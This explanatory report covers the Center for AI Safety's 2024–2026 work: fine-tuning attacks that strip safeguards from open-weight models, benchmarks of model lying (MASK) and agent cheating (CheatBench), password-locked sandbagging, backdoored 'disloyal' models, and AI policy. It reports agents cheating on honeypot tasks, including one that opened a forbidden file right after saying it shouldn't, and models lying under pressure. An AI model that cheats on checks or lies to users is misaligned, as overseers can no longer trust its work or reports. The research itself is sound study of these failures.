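| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| HEx-PHI (compliance with harmful requests, lower is better) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A developer would be unlikely to release a chatbot that had lost almost all its ability to do arithmetic. Scores on MMLU, the group's own benchmark, had fallen by about ten points, which did not reveal this collapse. The rise in compliance with harmful requests suggests that the new training had overwritten some of the earlier refusal training.

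The narrower claim, that TAR makes some fine-tuning attacks harder, held up. In the current version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, not thousands, and thank Qi, Wei, Carlini and two of their colleagues for discussions. Their paper and the one by Qi and colleagues were both published at ICLR 2025. Carlini had helped break image defenses published at the same conference in 2018.

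### The resemblance to image defenses

Both re-evaluations compared their results with the image defenses that had failed against attacks designed for them. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's protection to huge gradients in the first steps of an attacker's fine-tuning, which seemed to throw the attack off course. An attack adjusted to avoid this succeeded consistently. Several image defenses in 2018 had likewise disrupted the attacker's gradients without removing the weakness. TAR's developers had rejected their first loss function because it only hindered the attacker early on, and the final version apparently kept some of that flaw.

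Adversarial training was the one defense for images that had held up, but a version of it did poorly here. Mądry and colleagues could trust their simulated attacker because its searches had ended at similar losses, whereas repeated fine-tuning attacks on TAR ended at very different scores. Fine-tuning also has no norm bound. An attacker chooses the data, the number of steps and the training method, while TAR had trained against 64-step attacks from a limited set. A model that withstands those attacks may still fail against one with slightly different settings.

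Qi and colleagues suggested that defenders limit their claims as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover longer attacks or better drills.

### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Later tests have not changed the result much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Hendrycks co-authored, reviews the research. Papers that introduce a defense often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defenses lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and those that held out longer usually damaged the model's knowledge and fluency.

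Companies showed little sign of using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models, as of October 2025. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of fine-tuning the model for harm. Companies may have done work they didn't document, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also notes the lack of public evidence that leading developers rigorously test their open-weight models after removing the safeguards. The stakes are higher than with a closed model because a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. OpenAI could withdraw the overly flattering update of GPT-4o, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

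Filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, looks more durable than any defense added afterward, but Casper and colleagues limited this judgment to broad subjects such as biology. Filtering has been less effective against general tendencies, such as toxicity, and knowledge of narrow topics. It also doesn't help when a user supplies the missing knowledge in a document, but circuit breakers may. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers partly prevented models from using such knowledge, though fine-tuning removed this protection too.

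*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) provides further evidence that circuit breakers suppress abilities without erasing them. Its test models hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. One elicitation method recovered 99% of the ability from the ordinary locked model. After RR, the same method recovered none, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. RR resisted fine-tuning better here than Tamirisa and colleagues had found, though the task was different and there were only four training runs. With the password, however, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its original level, so the ability was intact.

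Researchers have also begun to build common tests for tamper resistance, like the one HarmBench provided for jailbreaks. *TamperBench* (2026), which claims to be the first such benchmark, responds to what it calls a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", with each team choosing its own attacks and metrics. It covers several kinds of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning without harmful intent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that even a complete set of fine-tuning attacks would miss some threats. People who run a model on their own computers can instead manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

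It is also unsettled how much resistance would be enough. Casper and colleagues pointed out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be harder, but they were unsure whether this would slow anyone down.

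## Checking what safety benchmarks measure, and the new tests of 2025 and 2026

In July 2024 Ren and colleagues measured how often a model could score higher on safety tests just by being more capable. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had proposed a rule on capabilities externalities in 2022 without giving a formula for it.

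### One capability score for each model

The team took 26 open-weight chat models, with between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters, and collected their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems. It then reduced the 12 scores to one number per model:

1. Arrange the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
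2. Find the first principal component $PC_1$, the direction along which the models differ most.
3. Project each model's row onto that direction, so that model *i* gets the capability score $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.

This single component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so one number describes their general ability fairly well.

Next, the team scored the same models on each safety test, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer. It compared the order of the models on the safety test with their order by capability, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and no models tie, the correlation among *n* models is

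$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The table shows five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Capability test 1 | Capability test 2 | Capability score | Moral knowledge | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −1.5 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1.0 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2.0 | 80 | 50 |

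Each capability test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's rescaled scores are −1.41 and −0.71. With two positively correlated tests, the first principal component weights both equally, at 0.71 each, which gives model A a capability score of −1.5. The moral knowledge ranking differs from the capability ranking only for B and C, each by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 90%. For resistance to attack, they add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%. A developer could raise the moral knowledge score just by building a bigger model, but that would probably not raise resistance to attack.

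For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. With only 26 models, a true correlation of zero would often come out as 20% or -20% by chance, so small differences between tests mean little.

### Which tests tracked capability

The table gives some of the results for chat models, except that the two image tests use vision models and their accuracy on ImageNet, and the calibration result uses accuracy on MMLU.

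| Safety test | What it measures | From Hendrycks's group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognizing hard photographs | Yes | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | No | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Predicting moral judgments | Yes | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | No | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | No | 78.7% |
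| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | No | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | No | 20.1% |
| RuLES, red team | Following rules under attack | Yes | 16.1% |
| HarmBench, GCG suffixes | Refusing harmful requests | Yes | −28.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | Classifying altered images | No | −41.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in games | Yes | −49.9% |
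| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | No | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | Yes | −87.5% |

The group's own tests had mixed results. ETHICS tracked the capability score almost as closely as MMLU did (83.2%), even though MMLU was one of the 12 tests that made up the score. ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct when ordinary networks labeled 2% of its photographs correctly, but by 2024 it had become nearly a second measure of ImageNet accuracy. HarmBench, RuLES and MACHIAVELLI did not track capability closely. WMDP's strong negative correlation with capability is less impressive than it looks, because WMDP is a knowledge test with the scale reversed. The correlation means that the problem WMDP measures gets worse as models scale.

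Ren and colleagues suggested that the difference between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI comes from what they test. ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes a moral consideration, which takes knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI measures how a model behaves. They warned against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, because predictions based on plausible arguments had often been wrong. Around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability.

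The result can also depend on the formula. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), because the score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. The root mean square calibration error leaves out the accuracy term, and its correlation was 20.1%, as shown in the table.

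Hendrycks and Dietterich had corrected for the same problem in 2019 with relative mCE, which subtracts a network's errors on clean images. Later researchers returned to measures without the correction. Ren and colleagues therefore doubted that people would keep following advice on how to use a benchmark once the benchmark became popular, and they wanted designers to build the correction into the metric. They also asked researchers who create new safety tests to report the correlation with capability.

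### What the correlations can't settle

Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to work on problems that persist as models grow, rather than those that shrink. This is reasonable if the aim is to add something that companies would not achieve anyway. But a high correlation between models' general ability and their safety scores does not show that a problem is unimportant. Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order of the models. If five models of increasing ability avoided dangerous mistakes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14% of the time, the correlation would be 100%, but all five would be unsafe. Whether scaling will solve the problem soon enough depends on how steeply the score rises and how high it must go. The team did examine the slopes for some tests, but its headline figures don't include them.

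The correlation might also reflect safety work, because the companies that spend the most on computing power may also spend the most on safety training. If so, stopping the safety work would weaken the trend. But pretrained models without chat training still had correlations of 70.3% on ETHICS and 69.7% on TruthfulQA, so a large part of the link existed before any such training.

Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more misconceptions, but scores later rose with size. A low correlation is ambiguous, since a test that assigned scores at random would have one too. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and noted that MACHIAVELLI scores hardly varied between models. Their method is most useful for checking claims of progress, because it shows whether a better model alone could explain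 a higher score, though not how much the problem matters.

### Lying and being wrong

TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation was awkward for the group because it had used the test in 2023 to show that steering a model's representations made the model more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, replaced TruthfulQA with MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test that separates honesty from accuracy. CAIS and Scale AI wrote 1,500 examples and kept 500 of them private to detect models that had been tuned to the public ones.

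A model lies, by their definition, if it makes a statement *S* that differs from its belief *B* and intends someone to accept *S* as true. It is inaccurate if *B* is false. Since nobody can look up a model's beliefs, the team defined a belief as an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward another one. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a situation that rewards a false statement, such as a press release for an embarrassed client, and record what it writes.
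2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, ask two related questions as well.
3. Have another language model translate each reply into a definite answer, or mark it as unclear.
4. Compare the answers with a program.

One item in the dataset is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%.

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
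| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Yes | No |

In the fourth row the statement is true and the model still lies, because it doesn't believe what it wrote.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some prompts give the model a motive to misstate a well-known fact or a fact from the instructions, and some test whether it repeats an earlier falsehood. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a false draft, or produce disinformation.

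Of ten leading models, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. Many replies were evasive, so no model gave a plainly honest answer more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%).

The second figure probably overstates how much worse large models behave. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so having no consistent belief to contradict counts in a model's favor. Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more chances to lie. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that scaling alone doesn't make models honest.

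Two checks support the scoring. Its verdicts matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, the model's answers matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven is small enough to compare 27% with 63%, but too large to rank models a few points apart. Some of the pressure prompts also test something other than honesty toward the user. A person who asks for disinformation knows it is false, so a model that writes it has failed to refuse a harmful request but has not deceived that person. Ren and colleagues count it as a lie because the text could deceive someone else.

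Neither of the two remedies tested worked well. Telling the models to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. LoRRA, the fine-tuning method from the group's 2023 work on representations, raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The MASK team also studied why some models lie more than others, using a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had introduced a month earlier in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model usually picks the one with the higher number. ETHICS had learned such numbers from people's comparisons rather than a model's.

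If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, any utility function will get at least one of the three choices wrong. The share of choices that the best-fitting function predicts therefore measures how coherent the model's preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles as expected utility theory requires. For example, if one outcome has a utility of 10 and another 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 5. They reported that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and concluded that correcting a model's outward behavior may not be enough to control the model.

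Critics object that such preferences are unstable. A model that must pick one of two options will do so even if it has no preference, and its choice may change with their wording or order. A utility function fitted to one question format shows that the model's answers are consistent in that format. Larger models may answer more consistently, as they did on MASK's neutral questions, without having stronger preferences about the outcomes.

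The best reply is to show that the fitted numbers predict behavior somewhere else. The MASK team added 20 outcomes to the original 510, half of them honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and half dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. For each model it computed

$$\Delta U = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{honest}}[U(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{dishonest}}[U(o)]$$

Models with a higher $\Delta U$ lied less under pressure. The correlation was −51.9% when the team included examples on which a model had no consistent belief, and stronger without them. This is some evidence that the numbers are not just an artifact of the question format. However, the team excluded models whose choices the utility function predicted less than 80% of the time, so the result covers only models that chose consistently. Training that makes a model sound honest could also raise both $\Delta U$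 and measured honesty without one causing the other.

### Three tests of ability

Other new tests openly measured ability. Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) succeeded MMLU as the group's hard test of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (April 2025) consists of virology questions, some with images, and the Remote Labor Index (October 2025) measures how far AI can automate remote work. On one page, the Center for AI Safety labels the exam and the index "Capability Benchmark" and the virology test "Biosecurity", and says it does not pursue research that makes models safer by improving their general capabilities.

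Measuring an ability doesn't improve it, so the tests don't break that rule directly. In *Safetywashing*, however, Ren and colleagues say benchmarks have two functions: they prompt developers to compete, and policymakers use them to learn what models can do. How well a capability test fits the rule depends on which function dominates.

The virology test fits best because it measures a skill that Hendrycks did not want AI to spread, so a high score is a reason for stronger safeguards. The Remote Labor Index is more ambiguous. The 2023 catalog of catastrophic risks included mass unemployment, and governments need to know how close it is, but a company that sells AI agents also has reason to aim for a high score.

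Humanity's Last Exam fits worst, because like MMLU it tests general knowledge and produces scores that developers can advertise. But it is openly presented as a test of knowledge, so nobody can easily pass off a higher score as a gain in safety. Critics have also said that some answers in its key are wrong, and such errors matter more as models improve. If 10% of the official answers were wrong (a hypothetical figure), a model that knew everything would score about 90%. A score of 95% would then suggest that the model had seen the answers, because it would have to match some of the wrong ones.

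### CheatBench

On September 28, 2026, CAIS returned to measuring behavior with *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). By then, AI agents, which can run programs and search through files, were engaging in proxy gaming, a problem on the 2021 list, during ordinary work. *CheatBench* cites agents that looked up reference solutions and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

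Each CheatBench task has an expectation of honest work, a clue that leads to a way of cheating (the honeypot), and an action that counts as cheating. In one task, a manager wants to assess how well the agent can design a protein that binds to a target. A leftover log shows where a colleague's successful designs are stored. Finding the log is allowed, but reading the colleague's file is cheating. After a checking program rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, and opened it in its next action.

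The ten categories count equally toward the overall average. For nine of them, the score is the share of tasks on which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far the agent's probability estimates move toward the user's opinion. The table shows four categories and the overall average, in percent.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten |
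|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 40 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

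Small changes to the setup had large effects on these rates. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Phan and colleagues left such reminders out of the main test because people rarely list every forbidden shortcut, and because a reminder hints that someone is checking. They also modified another researcher's chess test, replacing a sentence about beating the best chess programs with one about playing "other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, based on 20 games each.

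Scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Running Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose harness instead of Meta's own raised the model's average over nine categories from 41.6% to 96.6%. A CheatBench score therefore reflects a model's instructions and software as well as the model itself.

The rates probably also overstate how often agents cheat on work they can do. Phan and colleagues wanted success to appear possible, since an agent may try to repair a task that looks broken. In several environments, though, honest work can't succeed. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted wrong number, and every valid entry in the drawing competition stays in sixth place. This design is useful for showing what agents do after repeated failure, but it isn't typical of all their work.

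Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three current ones on matched tasks. They found fewer of the clues and acted less often on those they found. In the terms of the 2024 study, cheating may be a safety problem that grows with capability. But two older models are too few to establish a trend, and Claude Opus 5.5's low score suggests any such trend is avoidable.

Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This weakens the hope that agents behave well whenever they think someone is watching, but it doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, since an agent that searches widely is more likely both to notice the bait and to take it. Phan and colleagues cautioned that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

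### Functional wellbeing

In April 2026, Ren, Li and colleagues published *AI Wellbeing*, which applied the approach of *Utility Engineering* to language models' tendency to write as if they were happy or in distress. According to the Center for AI Safety, the team tested whether these expressions reflect a consistent property, which it called functional wellbeing, and did not claim that the models are conscious. It measured the property in several independent ways, and the measures agreed more closely in larger models. It also located a zero point between experiences that are good and bad for a model, and found that models try to end the bad ones when they can. Jailbreaking and verbal abuse lowered functional wellbeing, and creative work and kindness raised it.

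The growing agreement has at least two explanations. Larger models may have more definite states of this kind, or they may be better at imitating how a person with feelings would answer every type of question. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, proposed three tests for such claims:

- Do several measures of the state agree?
- Does the state predict behavior outside the setting that produced it?
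- If developers fine-tune a model to change its functional welfare, does it still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation history?

The main result of *AI Wellbeing*, that different measures agree, satisfies the first test. Its finding that models act to end bad experiences bears on the second test only if they do so outside the situations the team used to define a bad experience. Jhaveri and colleagues also argued that functional welfare is a matter of safety as well as ethics, and that developers should monitor it and train for it.

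Ren, Li and colleagues developed "euphorics", inputs optimized to raise a model's functional wellbeing without reducing its abilities. These inputs may raise the measured score without changing the underlying state. The same method can also be used to search for inputs that minimize wellbeing, and the team advised against such research without strong support from the community.

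## From laboratory papers to legislation and deterrence strategy, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 extinction warning recommended no policy, but within a year Hendrycks was helping to write a law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The CAIS Action Fund, the center's lobbying organization, co-sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to draft it and campaigning for it.

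### SB 1047

The final version covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers of covered models would have had to:

- protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely, before training began;
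- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
- test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules, and the bill protected employees who reported dangers. The 2023 catalog of catastrophic risks had already proposed audits and legal liability.

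Supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Musk, argued that leading companies had already promised to run such tests, so the bill would mainly make those promises legally binding. When Schmidt Sciences asked Hendrycks about priorities for policymakers, he similarly suggested that governments require companies to keep their voluntary commitments.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. They argued that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of models, and that Congress should set the rules instead of one state. Anthropic criticized an early version, but after Wiener amended it, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It did not formally endorse the bill. Hendrycks said in Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025) that no AI company except Musk's had officially supported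 it.

The hardest objection concerned open-weight models. The bill would have required developers to consider how other people might modify a model after its release, and critics said that no one could guarantee the outcome. The group's tamper-resistant training, which appeared in August 2024 while the legislature was considering the bill, offered a possible answer. A podcast summary, Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, concluded hopefully that companies like Meta might be able to release open models with durable guardrails. The re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues later weakened that answer. Without such a safeguard that worked, the bill could have discouraged companies from releasing the weights of their largest models. Its supporters might have accepted that for a model that could help build a weapon.

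The bill passed the legislature in August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. In the group's HarmBench tests, larger models were no easier or harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family, so size is a poor guide to how well safeguards hold. But in the group's *Safetywashing* study, hazardous knowledge rose closely with general ability, which supports using training compute to decide which models need testing first.

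Hendrycks blamed Silicon Valley for the veto and told Observer that the dispute was between public safety and corporate power. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The stake in Gray Swan

In July 2024, critics objected to Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan AI, a company founded by several of his co-authors that sells testing and protection for AI systems. They pointed out that a law requiring safety tests and outside audits would create customers for the company. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

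He had a real conflict of interest and was right to sell his stake, although he could have done so before the campaign. The conflict is weak evidence that money was his motive, because he had put catastrophic risk at the center of his work by 2021, well before Gray Swan existed, and the bill would have applied to only a handful of developers. Selling his stake also did not remove his co-authors' interests. The challenge to the investors was fair, but their holdings had no bearing on whether audits would make anyone safer.

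### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks turned from state law to relations between countries with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Center for AI Safety summarizes the strategy as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

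Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' weights from theft and train the models to resist misuse. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and army, and making chips at home so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. This is in tension with the 2023 catalog, which named the AI race as a source of catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to resolve the tension by encouraging competition in chips and ordinary applications while discouraging a race to superintelligence, though the same chips can be used for ordinary applications and for superintelligence.

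The deterrence argument, which the authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), runs as follows:

1. AI that can do AI research without people might improve very quickly, and the country that controlled the result could gain a decisive military advantage.
2. If that country lost control of the system instead, the danger would reach its rivals too.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.
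4. They have the means. Spies can watch a laboratory, hackers can corrupt a training run, and missiles can destroy a data center or its power supply.
5. A government that understands this will not begin a bid for superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented this partly as a description of the existing situation. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating in advance how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and helping rivals tell ordinary AI use from a bid for dominance. They also opposed a secret government crash program like the Manhattan Project, arguing that China would notice it and try to stop it.

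The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, objected that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. A country facing a nuclear threat can wait to see whether missiles are coming, but under MAIM it must strike before it knows what the rival's project will produce.

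Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubted steps 4 and 5. Rivals may not be able to see how close a project is to superintelligence, and sabotage may only delay it. Rivals must both notice a project in time and stop it, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 70% chance of noticing a secret project in time and their attack then has a 70% chance of stopping it. The project has a 51% chance of surviving (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A government that expects to win everything if it succeeds may accept those odds.

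Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at CAIS, replied to the critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information or an attack that always works, and that nuclear deterrence had its own uncertainties. In their view, large data centers are hard to hide and AI companies are poor at keeping secrets. They also thought the alternatives were worse, because a country that ignores the problem either races or lets a rival win.

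The point about data centers is persuasive while progress depends on enormous amounts of computing power, but less so if a breakthrough comes from a better algorithm, which has no physical footprint. The comparison with alternatives also leaves out what happens when deterrence fails. A government might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and start a war over it. Clear red lines would reduce this risk, but "an AI that can do AI research without people" is a matter of degree, and companies have been approaching it gradually.

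### Deterrence by betrayal

*AI Deterrence by Betrayal* (May 2026), which Hendrycks wrote with Khoja, Mazeika, Phan and others, adds another reason for caution. An AI system can betray its users because an adversary has secretly changed its loyalties or openly taken it over, or because its developers made a mistake in training. The paper covers the two deliberate kinds of betrayal.

As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* explains the argument, many parties have a motive to make an AI model secretly disloyal. A country could gain from making an enemy's autonomous weapons attack their own side. A company might give its model secret instructions to resist military uses the company objects to, and a programmer who had lost a job to AI might want revenge. Tampering with a model could be easy, because developers train models on a large share of the internet and can't check all of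 it for text planted to influence the model. A government or company that fears betrayal by its AI systems would then hesitate to give them important work, especially AI research, since a disloyal model could make its successor disloyal too.

This argument is based on planted hidden behavior, which the group had studied for years. The group's trojan competitions partly support it, since entrants easily detected trojans in image classifiers but could hardly find the triggers planted in a language model.

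The paper is also in tension with the 2021 agenda, which had asked for ways to detect such behavior. If researchers succeeded, decision-makers would have less reason to fear betrayal, and the deterrent would weaken. Hendrycks could answer that safer models are worth more than a deterrent, and that the threat is useful only in the meantime.

The threat also works only on people who believe in it. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic's regulatory filing before its public share sale in November 2026 described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next. The company presented this cycle as a competitive advantage, while the paper expects developers to approach it with suspicion.

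### Advising the companies

Hendrycks warned about a race between AI companies while advising two of them. Musk founded xAI in July 2023 and made him its safety adviser, Time reported that year. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for other companies. He said that he and the company had already been collaborating on research, according to Goldman's *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (2024). Scale AI pays him $12 a year. It was also a partner in several of the group's benchmarks, including WMDP and MASK, and Wang co-wrote the deterrence paper.

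Hendrycks told Observer that much of the work is estimating risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, keeping models below set danger thresholds, and making the thresholds stricter over time. He said that after xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2025, the company added more checks and delays before releasing updates. He also works on measuring political bias, including what he calls covert activism, where a model presents only good facts about one side and only bad facts about the other. CAIS published research on this in May 2026 that defines covert bias as inconsistency between a model's answers, which cannot be detected from a single answer.

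His nominal pay suggests that he isn't advising for the money, but it doesn't show what his advice achieves. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 gives some indication. It adopted the group's MASK test and set a limit requiring models to lie less than half the time. By the group's published results, GPT-4o would have passed and xAI's Grok 2 would have failed. A measurable limit in company policy is better than a promise to be honest, but allowing a model to lie nearly half the time under pressure is a low standard.

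### The campaign of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its central charge is that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its commitments.

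At least 80 people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and CAIS later counted more than 1,000. The signatories included Nobel laureates and Fields medalists. Thomas Dietterich, who had built ImageNet-C with Hendrycks, also signed, as did Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 review of safeguards for open-weight models. Leaders of the movement to pause AI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development. As in 2023, people who disagree about what should happen next signed a short text that proposed no law. This statement was aimed at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, had signed the 2023 one.

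In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) identifies this as the center of CAIS's accusation against the company. CAIS also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly favoring regulation.

Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment, but Amodei had replied to similar criticism in October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei cited SB 53, strict filtering of biological content, the delayed release of the Mythos model and the company's refusal to sell to firms based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had sacrificed a great deal in these cases, but held that a company can be the best available and still fall short of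 what the situation requires. The two lists are compatible, since a company can give up sales for safety while speeding up the research it calls dangerous.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that other safety organizations had said little because Anthropic's leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers fear losing money or jobs. Financial dependence can discourage criticism, but "sole funder" is too strong. CAIS's own history contradicts that claim, since Open Philanthropy paid for its trojan competition prizes and Schmidt Sciences funds the researchers who now get access to CAIS's computing cluster.

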